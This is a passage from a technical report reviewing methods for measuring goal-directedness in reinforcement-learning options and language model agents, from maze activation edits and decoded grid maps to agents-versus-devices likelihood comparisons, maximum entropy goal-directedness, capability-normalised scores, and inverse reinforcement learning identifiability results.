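This edit repeats the "move the target" test without changing the picture on the screen. Watching the agent could show that it follows cheese, but the edit also shows which numbers carry the cheese's position to the part of the network that chooses actions.

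The edits gave only partial control over where the agent went. Mini and colleagues measured this control by the agent's typical probability, per step, of taking the direct route to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. At a steady 0.695 per step, the agent would complete a ten-step route without deviating only about 3% of the time. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

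They describe the 11 channels as goal representations, but I think "cheese detectors" fits the evidence at least as well. Holding a match under a thermostat's sensor will turn the heating off, which shows that the sensor matters but not what temperature the thermostat is set to. Similarly, the edited network behaves as if it had detected cheese where there is none, but this doesn't show where the network stores its tendency to approach cheese. Another of their results suggests that there is no simple way to turn that tendency up or down. They computed the difference that the presence of cheese makes to the activations. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it a second time didn't make the agent more likely to do so.

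### Classifying policies by how they arose

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask a more general question: does a policy look like the product of optimising anything at all? They compare two ways of generating a policy π. One picks a policy at random. The other picks a reward function at random and finds a near-optimal policy for it. They define goal-directedness as

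G(π) = P(π | chosen by reward) / P(π | chosen at random).

If half the policies come from each source, G equals p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that π came from a reward. A classifier that estimates p is therefore enough to estimate G. For example, if p = 0.9, G is 9.

They trained such classifiers on policies for small environments with 10 states and 4 actions. The most useful clue was the number of states in which a policy stays put, which is lower for policies that optimise a reward than for random policies. In the nine-cell corridor, a policy that picks left, right or stay at random for each cell stays put in 3.7 of the nine cells on average, counting moves into a wall. The option that climbs e₁ and the policy of always moving right both stay put only in cell 9. The clue would correctly mark both as unlike random policies, but it gives no grounds for calling one purposeful and the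 other a reflex.

Those classifiers used features of the policy, not the network's internals. Xu and Rivera used activations in one experiment, with the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) of a set of maths problems, and others on only one random token per problem, as an analogue of frequent and rare rewards. A classifier could distinguish the two groups by their activations, and it also worked on copies trained with a different set of problems. It placed copies trained on ten tokens per problem between the two groups.

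This result suggests that the pattern of feedback in training leaves a recognisable trace in a network. Xu and Rivera call it preliminary evidence that classifiers of goal-directedness are feasible for language models. But a model trained on one token per problem doesn't obviously have more of a goal than a model trained on every token. Before using such a classifier on options, one would want to check that it predicts behaviour, such as whether the agent finds a way round a new obstacle.

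### Comparing actions with a decoded map

The Pong result left open whether an agent had the wrong goal or the wrong idea of its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, try to answer that kind of question by examining both behaviour and activations. Their agent is GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. It receives a grid as text and must move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids range from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

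Arghal and colleagues first tested the agent's behaviour. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to performance, nor did swapping the start and the goal, which suggests that the agent wasn't relying on habits tied to particular layouts. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the agent fetched it and succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Langosco and colleagues' key collector had learned its habit from the training reward, but Arghal and colleagues suspect that the language model had learned to associate keys with progress from its training text.

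They then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the contents of every square from the language model's activations. The resulting map was right for up to about 76% of squares, depending on the size of the grid. It tended to mark several squares near the true goal as the goal. Finally, they worked out the best moves on this map and compared them with the agent's actual moves.

On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of its mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct moves on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Behaviour alone could not have supported that conclusion, because mistakes from either cause look the same from the outside.

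I'm less confident than they are about the 57.9%. On an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so an arbitrary move would fit an arbitrary wrong map about half the time. In a maze, usually only one move is optimal, so the rate would be nearer a quarter. The reported rates follow the same trend, falling from 88.4% on nearly open grids to 37.4% in mazes. They are higher than these rough chance levels, but a proper comparison would use maps that misplace the agent and goal at random by similar distances.

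The real grid also predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did, at about 87% against 82.5%. The researchers explain that they had to choose a single goal square from a blurry map. That is reasonable, but it means the map is a rough reconstruction of whatever the model uses.

It is also uncertain whether the model uses this information. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or goal had moved. This changed the model's choice of action only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probe had read the map, did not change the choice. In the maze network, by contrast, a single edit often changed the route, which is much better evidence that the edited activations affect what the network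 does.

### A protocol for an option said to seek a ladder

Suppose an option walks to a ladder and stays at its foot, and an observer says that it wants the ladder. The room has a floor of nine cells. The option starts in cell 3, and the ladder is in cell 9, next to the right-hand wall. Four explanations fit equally well:

- Place goal: the agent is trying to be in cell 9.
- Object goal: it is trying to be at a ladder, wherever that is.
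- Direction: it is trying to get as far right as possible.
- Fixed sequence: it moves right six times and then stays where it is.

The table gives the cell where each explanation predicts the agent will end up. Apart from the listed change, the room is always the original. In the last two rows, the experimenter opens the wall and adds cells 10 to 15.

| Change | Place goal | Object goal | Direction | Fixed sequence |
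|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start in cell 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Block cell 6, leaving a detour that begins to the left | 9, by the detour | 9, by the detour | 9, by the detour | 5, against the block |
| Move the ladder to cell 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Remove the ladder | 9 | No fixed end point | 9 | 9 |
| Open the wall | 9 | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Open the wall, and put the agent in cell 11 after three moves | Back to 9 | Back to 9 | 15 | 14 |

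Each column has its own pattern, though no single row separates all four. A new start identifies the fixed sequence, moving the ladder identifies the object goal, and opening the wall identifies the direction. Displacing the agent checks these results, because only an agent with a place or object goal would turn round.

The blocked route needs the most care. An agent that looks only one step ahead will get stuck at the block whatever its goal is, because the detour begins with a move in the wrong direction. Finding the detour is therefore good evidence against a fixed sequence, but failure to find it gives little evidence about the goal. An agent with a simple reflex of pressing right would also get stuck, and would otherwise behave like one with the direction goal. Before counting any failure against a goal, the experimenter should confirm that the agent can walk left and use the detour,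 for example by training a copy of it to do so.

The changes can also affect relevant things besides their target, and Atrey and colleagues give teleporting the agent as an example. A trained option sees the last few frames and has never met a sudden jump between them. It would be wise to wait a few frames before judging its response, and to run a control in which the agent jumps and lands in the same cell. Moving the ladder also changes the image, so another control should move an irrelevant object of similar size. If the option fails there too, the problem is unfamiliar images, not the ladder.

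Real options may not fit any one column. The maze agent went for the cheese more readily when the cheese was close, and an option could likewise go right unless a ladder is nearby. To find this out, the researcher has to move the ladder to several cells, not just cell 1. As with the occupancy maps, each test needs repeated runs with small random disturbances. The researcher should also fix the predictions in advance and test every option in the set.

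*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) reads the positions of objects from the console's memory and can write new values into it, which offers a way to move a character mid-run. Ladders are harder to move because in Kangaroo, for instance, their positions aren't stored in the memory that such software can edit. JAXtari can move them, but its version of a game differs slightly from the one OCAtari uses, and these differences prevent trained policies from transferring. A researcher would therefore have to discover the options again inside JAXtari.

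No study discussed in this report runs this battery of tests on discovered options, though such a study may exist elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues used the most similar method, with the moved coin and the passable wall, but their agents learned from a reward that people had chosen. Lintunen and Machado ran two discovered options in unseen rooms, but a new room changes the layout, the objects and the starting point at once.

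## Comparing a goal explanation with a reflex explanation numerically

Trained options make mistakes, so neither "it is heading for the ladder" nor "it keeps pressing right" is likely to predict every action. An observer can still compare the two by calculating how probable the agent's actions are under each explanation. The explanation that gives them the higher probability gains support, and Bayes' rule determines how much. The calculation is easy, but choosing which goals and reflexes to compare is harder and can reverse the result.

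### Devices and agents in a grid

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) bases such a comparison on Dennett's idea that people explain some systems by mechanism and others by beliefs and desires. In the paper, a system is a *device* when described by how its outputs depend on its inputs and an *agent* when described by what it optimises, so the same system can be both. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way. The go program AlphaGo, however, contains a network that plays well without searching ahead. Describing that network as a device means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, while describing it as an agent only takes saying that its goal is to win. A goal can therefore be the better description even of a system that does no planning when it acts.

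Their test case is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenters could make the triangle follow any sequence of moves, so it needed no goal of its own, and the calculation uses only its path. It goes as follows:

1. Build the device explanation. A device responds to the kind of cell in front of it (wall, empty, or one of the four balloons) and to its own last move. That makes 24 situations and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible sets of fixed responses. The device may also deviate from its usual response. If it made the same move on all n earlier visits to a situation, the explanation gives that move a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4) on the next visit. This is 1/4 at first, then 2/5, then 1/2.
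2. Build the agent explanation. There are four goals, one per balloon. For each goal, a program works out the best moves from every cell. The agent makes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. Since ε is unknown, the program averages over all values from 0 to 1. If each of T moves was the only best move, the path has a probability of 1/(T + 1) under that goal. The program then averages over the four goals.
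3. Give each explanation a prior probability of one half.
4. Apply Bayes' rule. If the moves have probability M_g under the agent explanation and M_d under the device explanation, then P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The probabilities are tiny, so Orseau and colleagues report negative log likelihoods, −ln M_d and −ln M_g. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent |
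|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the path straight to a balloon, the gap is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85. The moves were therefore e^6.85, or about 944, times as probable under the agent explanation. With equal priors,

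P(agent | moves) = 1 / (1 + e^−6.85) ≈ 0.999.

An observer who began by thinking devices a thousand times more common than agents would end up at 49%.

In the wall-following example, a short rule about turning predicts the triangle's moves far better than any of the four goals. (The paper prints a posterior that corresponds to a gap of 17.24, but its likelihoods differ by 25.46. Both gaps overwhelmingly favour the device explanation.) The result is a useful warning, because people could easily say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls". However, "avoid walls" was not one of the four goals, so the calculation did not test that description.

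The calculation is also limited by its assumption that one of the two explanations is right. For the random path, it gives a device a posterior probability of 92%, even though guessing each move with probability 1/4 would give a negative log-likelihood of 100 × ln 4 = 138.63, which is better than either explanation achieves. It is therefore worth checking that the favoured explanation also beats chance.

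### Changing goals midway

People often abandon one goal for another, and a path that serves two goals in turn looks inefficient for either. In one test, the triangle heads for one balloon, then turns towards the green one. The device explanation scores 64.49 and an agent with a single fixed goal scores 92.14. Lower scores are better, so the device explanation does much better here.

Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent to switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. The agent's score fell to 30.30, which is better than the device's score by 34. Each switch adds roughly ln(t + 1) + ln 4 to the score, or about 4.4 at step 20, so explaining every move with a new goal would make the score much worse.

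This addition is sensible, but it moved the result by almost 62 units without any change in the behaviour. The device had no matching freedom to switch from one set of responses to another. An option that goes right and then climbs a ladder might look like an agent with two goals partly because the comparison didn't include a device with two phases.

A more ambitious version would include every computable device and give shorter programs more weight. Some of those programs contain a planner, so any agent can also be written as a device by adding the planner's code, which has a fixed length. This limits how far the agent explanation can lead, however long the record. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalising programs that take long to run. But the penalty doesn't apply to the agent explanation's planning, so almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling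 the penalty on the length of the goal. The factor of two is a judgement about how to compare the explanations fairly, and it can't be derived from the observed behaviour.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how much better a goal predicts an agent's decisions than chance does. They call this measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. A utility function U assigns a number to each outcome, and a policy is goal-directed with respect to U to the extent that the hypothesis "it optimises U" predicts its decisions.

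A hypothesis about U makes no predictions until it says how competent the agent is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that some policy could achieve. For each one, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. In the environments considered here, these policies favour actions with higher expected utility, and a single parameter β sets how strongly. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy approaches perfect play. The score for a policy π is

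MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/|A|) ) ],

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions, π_β(a | s) is the predicted probability of the action taken, and |A| is the number of available actions.

The first example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is an 80% chance that it will do so. The average log probability of this prediction is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gives ln ½ = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

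The formula also limits each decision's contribution to ln 4, or about 1.39, because a log probability can't exceed 0 and chance gives −ln 4 with four actions. An agent reaches this maximum only if it always takes the single best action. If two actions are equally good, the model splits its prediction between them and the contribution drops to ln 2, even if the agent always picks the same one.

An agent that does as badly as possible on U scores as high as one that does as well as possible, because U predicts both agents' behaviour equally well. This matters for eigenoptions, which come in pairs, one climbing a surface and the other descending it. Both could score the same on "height", so a researcher would also have to report the sign of β to tell them apart.

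### Keeping the goal from copying the behaviour

Any fixed policy maximises some utility function, such as one that awards a point whenever the agent takes the action the policy specifies. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove more generally that every system can be interpreted, perhaps trivially, as ideally pursuing some goal given some beliefs. Comparing a goal explanation with a reflex explanation therefore means little unless we restrict which goals are allowed.

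MacDermott and colleagues let utility depend only on chosen variables, such as the agent's position, and not on its actions. Under this restriction, a policy that stays put in every cell of the nine-cell corridor cannot get a perfect score. A perfect score would require staying to be the only best action in both cell 4 and cell 5, so each cell would have to be better than the other.

But always moving right still gets the maximum score under the restriction. If utility is 1 for each step spent in cell 9, moving right is the only best action in cells 1 to 8. The eight moves score 8 × ln 3 = 8.79, and the option that climbs e₁ gets the same score. MEG compares a goal with chance, so a high score isn't evidence against a reflex. The ratio from Xu and Rivera has the same limitation. Of the three methods, only the comparison by Orseau and colleagues includes fitted reflexes.

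### What the MEG experiments found

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it upwards. They computed MEG for the true reward and searched for the utility function over positions that gave the highest MEG.

First they made the agent act at random a fraction ε of the time. With the true reward, its score was 2.4 at ε = 0.1, 0.20 at ε = 0.5 and 0.008 at ε = 0.9. With the best utility function found, the scores were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09. Then they studied optimal policies while enlarging the goal region.

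| Squares in the goal region | MEG, true reward | MEG, best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A bigger target is easier to hit, so hitting it is weaker evidence of aiming, and the score on the true reward falls by about half. The other score stays high because the agent always goes to the nearest goal squares. A utility function that covers only those squares predicts its path better than the reward it was actually given. An observer who trusted the highest score would therefore attribute a narrower goal than the assigned reward. (With one goal square, the search did worse than the true reward. MacDermott and colleagues warn that it gives only a lower bound.)

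The drop from 37.8 for an optimal policy to 2.4 with 10% random actions looks too steep for such a small change. This is probably because the MEG model assumes that disastrous mistakes are much rarer than harmless ones, whereas this agent was as likely to slip beside the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues' model treats all mistakes alike and would probably penalise the agent less. The score therefore depends on an assumption about which mistakes goal-seekers make, as well as on the goal.

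MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect a target only through an intermediate variable, it scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. A high score for an intermediate variable is therefore no reason to think that variable was the agent's final goal.

### No goal, or no ability?

A low score is ambiguous because the agent may lack either the goal or the ability to reach it. Arghal and colleagues call capability a confounder for this reason. They let their language model see the whole grid partly because models did so badly with a partial view that it would have been hard to tell a missing goal from a missing ability.

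Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, build ability into the measure. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which an agent uses its capabilities towards a given goal:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

Here R is the agent's average return, R₀ is the return from random actions, and R_c is the best return possible for an agent with the same relevant abilities. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as its abilities allow, even if it failed the task. A score above 1 means the researchers misjudged those abilities.

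The hard part is finding R_c. Everitt and colleagues split a task into parts and tested each part alone. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower, but it can measure the blocks only with a noisy ruler. The researchers first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. R_c is the average height of the towers this simulated builder makes.

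Most of the models, all from spring 2025 or earlier, fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but kept measuring each one only once. On a planning task that no model solved perfectly, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness because they did about as well as their separate skills predicted. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at carrying out a building plan in isolation but no better than the others at the whole task, so its goal-directedness was lower. The method assumes that a small task needs less motivation than a large one. If a model didn't use its full ability on the small tasks either, R_c would be too low and the model would look more goal-directed than it is.

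The same correction helps with short-sighted options. On the normalised e₃ surface in the nine-cell corridor, an agent that looks one step ahead goes from cell 7 to the lower peak in cell 9 and gains 2.00 in height. A far-sighted planner would gain 2.31 by going to cell 4, and an agent that moves at random for a long time ends up 1.00 higher on average. Measured against the planner, the option's score is (2.00 − 1.00)/(2.31 − 1.00) = 0.76. Measured against the best that a one-step agent can do, it is 1, so all of the shortfall is due to the option looking only one step ahead.

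However, any reflex can score as fully goal-directed if the class of "equally capable" policies is narrow enough. If the class contains only constant actions, for example, always moving right also scores 1 from cell 7, because no other constant action does better.

### Absent cheese, stones and black holes

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that none of these numbers measures goal-directedness objectively. Part of their argument uses variations of the mouse example.

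Rajcic and Søgaard argue that if there is no cheese in the grid, no strategy is better than any other, so wandering can't be distinguished from searching. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, since any agent would be directed towards anything beyond its influence. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero in such cases. When every policy has the same expected utility, the only maximum entropy policy is random choice, which predicts behaviour no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours are rated equally goal-directed. That is true, but it matters little if the score measures evidence. MacDermott and colleagues interpret it this way, and they say that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness.

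Next, a stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so its behaviour trivially matches the best it could do. MEG again gives zero, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the proof may cover this case. They suggest that conditioning on capability could also deal with it in theory. But applied literally, the formula gives 0/0, because the stone's best possible return equals the random one. Conditioning on capability therefore isn't enough, and it helps to report separately how much influence the agent had. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) separates an "intention quotient", which measures how close a policy comes to the best one for achieving something, from "agency", which is the gap between the best and worst policies. If the gap is small, a high quotient is little evidence of intention.

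In the third example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. If utility depends only on whether the mouse falls in, every policy does equally well and MEG is zero. If the chosen variables also record which side the mouse entered from, a mouse that always goes left can score ln 2. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on how one formalises the situation, but both answers are reasonable here, since the mouse has shown a preference for the left and none for the hole. An option that ends up in a trap gets little credit for the same reason.

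Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is much harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger? Would it still go if it could eat the cheese only later? Adding a condition to a goal gives a new goal, and the recorded behaviour may fit both. MEG can rank some such pairs, as CliffWorld showed, but it scores the narrower goal higher because an agent is less likely to achieve that goal by accident. When the same action is best for "be in cell 9" and "be at the ladder" in every recorded state, the two goals get identical scores. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour in the situations where they measured it, and they leave altered situations for future work.

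Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice that react to each other in the grid. Each mouse's best move then depends on the other's strategy, which can make the calculation intractable. This is a serious problem for systems that deal with people or other learning agents. It is less serious for a single option in an Atari game, where the ghosts and cars follow a fixed program and can be treated as part of the environment.

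### Which reflexes and goals would be fair for an option

The corridor shows how much the choice of devices matters. The table below gives negative log likelihoods for two records, calculated with Orseau and colleagues' treatment of errors. The first record is a run from cell 1 to cell 9. The second combines a run from cell 1 to cell 5 with a run from cell 9 to cell 5. Each record contains eight moves, and the available actions are left, right and stay.

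| Explanation | Cell 1 to 9 | Cells 1 and 9 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: one of the nine cells | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Device with a separate response for each cell | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Device with one constant action | 3.3 | 8.5 |

The run to cell 9 has a 99% probability of coming from a goal-seeker if the only alternatives are devices with a separate response for each cell, but 26% if the alternatives are the three constant-action devices. For the runs to cell 5, the probability is at least 98% in both comparisons, so that evidence depends much less on the choice of devices.

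Repeating a run can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If a deterministic option makes the same trip from cell 1 to cell 9 a hundred times, the trips still amount to one observation, but the goal's lead over the cell-by-cell device grows from 4.5 to about 59. Most of the increase occurs because the original method uses one error rate for the agent's whole path but estimates a separate one for the device in each situation. With a single shared error rate, the lead would level off at about 6.6.

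In Freeway, the obvious reflex to include is "always press up". Suppose, with invented figures, that a record contains 100 decisions and a planner heading for the top would wait for a car on ten of them. One policy presses up every time, while another presses up 90 times, waits ten times, and matches the planner's choice on 98 decisions. The goal explanation allows ten possible target heights.

| Explanation | Always presses up | Usually waits for cars |
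|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 109.9 | 109.9 |
| Goal: one of ten heights | 44.3 | 16.8 |
| One constant action | 5.7 | 43.1 |
| Reflex that also responds to a car ahead | 6.8 | 16.7 |

The policy that always presses up looks strongly goal-directed when random actions are the only alternative explanation, with the goal explanation ahead by about 66. When the devices also include constant actions, the goal explanation falls behind by almost 39. For the policy that waits, the goal explanation beats every constant action by 26 but ties with a reflex that has one extra input. More episodes of ordinary play wouldn't break the tie, because "go up unless a car is in the way" and "get to the top" lead to the same actions. Option #445 scored more than the best constant action, so a reflex of this kind could well explain it as well as a goal does.

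A fair list of devices for an Atari option would therefore include constant actions, fixed sequences and simple responses to nearby objects. The devices should receive the same screen as the option, or the same memory if the option uses that. If all the goals start out equally likely, a list of N goals adds about ln N to the score, or 4.6 for 100 regions of the screen. Researchers should fix the list of goals before they look at the behaviour, and it should include the assigned reward and short-sighted pursuit of each goal. Without short-sighted pursuit, an option that gets stuck behind a dip will look like a device.

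The length of an eigenpurpose's description depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who has the full list of 1,024 can write "number 445", which takes ln 1,024 = 6.9 nats. Someone who has to write out its 1,024 weights at eight bits each needs about 5,700 nats, and the comparison would then favour almost any reflex explanation. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, since they define the result as the probability for a particular observer.

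Testing every option also requires a stricter threshold. If the device explanation is true, the chance that the evidence favours the agent explanation by a factor of K or more is at most 1/K. A factor of 944, as for the triangle that went straight to a balloon, is strong evidence when only one path is tested, but among 1,024 devices about one could reach it by luck.

No published study appears to have made this comparison for discovered options. Machado and colleagues compared their 2017 options with an agent that moved at random, but not with fitted reflexes. Lintunen and Machado found that options multiplied Wayfarer's median score on ten hard games by 2.51 after 100 million frames. That shows the options are useful, but a good reflex can be useful too. Working out the best action for every candidate goal would take a lot of computation in a full Atari game. In the four-room grid, one can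 compute both the eigenpurposes and the best routes exactly, and the whole comparison would run on a laptop.

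## What behaviour cannot settle: mathematical results

Even if a researcher knew exactly what an option would do in every state, many different rewards would still fit. Theorists of *inverse reinforcement learning*, the inference of a reward from behaviour, have worked out how much of the reward cannot be determined this way. Some of the undetermined part never affects what the option does, but the rest matters as soon as the option meets a new situation.

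A large set of rewards can make the same policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this basic difficulty "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In the extreme case, the reward is always zero, so all policies earn the same and every policy is optimal. A zero reward therefore fits the option that climbs e₁ in the nine-cell corridor, the option that descends it, and an agent that wanders at random.

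Excluding the all-zero reward doesn't help much. Always moving right is optimal under a reward for climbing any surface that rises from left to right, and also under a reward given only in cell 9. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. They also added an adjustable penalty that, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favours sparse rewards, which are zero in most states. For an agent that always moves right in the corridor, with γ = 0.9, a moderate penalty leaves a reward only in cell 9. An observer who applied this method to the e₁ eigenoption would infer something like a covering option's reward, simply because the penalty favours sparse rewards.

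### Climbing and being high up

An eigenpurpose rewards the agent for gaining height on a surface e. A designer could instead reward it for being high up, however it got there. Nobody could tell these rewards apart by watching an optimal agent, even though they seem to express different motives.

The reason comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for any function Φ of the state, never changes which policies are optimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build on this result. To apply it to the eigenpurpose, let Φ be e and split the reward in two:

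e(s′) − e(s) = (1 − γ)e(s′) + [γe(s′) − e(s)]

Now add up the discounted brackets along a route s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γe(s₁) − e(s₀)] + γ[γe(s₂) − e(s₁)] + γ²[γe(s₃) − e(s₂)] + …

The term γe(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term. After n steps the total is γⁿe(sₙ) − e(s₀). The first part shrinks to zero as n grows, which leaves −e(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so the brackets contribute the same amount under every policy. The remaining term, (1 − γ)e(s′), rewards the agent for being in a high state.

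We can check this on the normalised e₃ surface, which has a higher peak in cell 4 and a lower one in cell 9. The table compares the discounted returns for an agent that starts in cell 9 and never stops.

| Discount factor and route | Reward for climbing | Reward for being high up |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, stay in cell 9 | 0 | 1.00 |
| γ = 0.9, cross to cell 4 and stay there | −0.28 | 0.72 |
| γ = 0.99, stay in cell 9 | 0 | 1.00 |
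| γ = 0.99, cross to cell 4 and stay there | 0.24 | 1.24 |

The two rewards always differ by 1.00, the height of the starting cell, so they favour the same route.

The agreement covers bad policies as well as optimal ones. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by some combination of shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and changes that leave each action's expected reward the same. Skalse and colleagues also consider a standard model of an imperfect agent, which makes a mistake less often the more reward it would lose. Shaping doesn't change this agent's policy, so even its mistakes would follow the same pattern under either reward.

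Watching the agent learn may not help either. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that has no shaping rewards but starts from different estimates. For a broad class of policies, the two also behave identically. A learner that earns reward for climbing and starts with estimates of zero could therefore be indistinguishable from one that earns reward for height and starts with the estimate e(s) in each state s.

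### What stopping adds

In the eigenoptions that Machado and colleagues defined in 2017, the agent can stop at any step and gets no reward for stopping, which breaks the equivalence. If the agent stops in state s_T after T steps, the brackets add up to γᵀe(s_T) − e(s₀), and the first term now depends on the agent's choices. To make "be high up" match "climb" again, the designer has to give the agent a reward of e(s) for stopping in state s.

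An agent that stays in s forever and receives a reward of (1 − γ)e(s) at every step gets a discounted total of (1 − γ)e(s) × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = e(s). Stopping in s must therefore be worth exactly as much as staying there forever.

Behaviour can change completely if stopping carries no reward or penalty. On the e₁ surface with γ = 0.5, an agent rewarded for height stops at once if it starts in cell 1, the lowest point, because the next few cells have negative heights and the positive ones are too far away to outweigh them after discounting. An agent that starts in cell 9 never stops, because each further step there earns positive reward. The eigenoption instead leaves cell 1 and stops in cell 9.

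When an agent is free to choose when to stop, its choice also gives the observer information about its rewards. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best for an agent that runs forever, but it can for one that is able to stop. Subtracting 0.2 from the reward for each step on the e₁ surface would make the option stop in cell 8, because the last step gains only 0.12. Adding 0.2 to each step's reward would keep the option from ever stopping.

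Wayfarer's options don't choose when to stop, so an observer can't learn anything from when they stop. Their reward over three steps splits as before, with γ³ in place of γ. "It is trying to raise u" and "it is trying to be where u is high" therefore describe equally well what Lintunen and Machado trained those options to do.

### The opposite reward with the opposite planner

So far we have assumed that the agent tries to get as much reward as it can, perhaps with some mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They explain a policy by a reward and a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner may be rational, short-sighted or perverse. A pair of planner and reward fits if the planner turns that reward into the observed policy.

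With that much freedom, every reward fits every policy, because some planner ignores the reward and produces the policy anyway. The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they show that this doesn't single out the intended one. For an option that climbs e₁ by looking one step ahead, all of these fit:

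- a reward for climbing, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward (the intended pair)
- a reward for descending, with a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward
- a reward of zero, with a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward
- a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward.

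The descending pair differs from the intended one by two minus signs, which add almost no length to a program in any ordinary programming language. Any pair can be changed in the same way, by reversing the reward and having the planner reverse it back. The last two pairs need little beyond a description of the policy. No pair that fits can be much simpler than that description, since anyone who has the pair can compute the policy from it.

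Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that for human beings the sensible pair is *more* complex than the silly ones, because it has to record how strong each of our biases is. They support this with qualitative arguments and state it as a conjecture. Eigenoptions are probably an easier case. The shortest description of an Atari eigenoption's policy may well be the eigenpurpose plus the one-step rule, which would make the intended pair about as short as any other. But this is only a tie, and the descending pair shares it. (The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the intended pair has a one-character name.)

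The pair and its reversal predict the same action in every environment, so more observation can't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable planning or a likely reward, which don't come from observation alone. Orseau and colleagues already make one such assumption in their numerical comparison, where the goal-seeker usually makes the best move for its goal.

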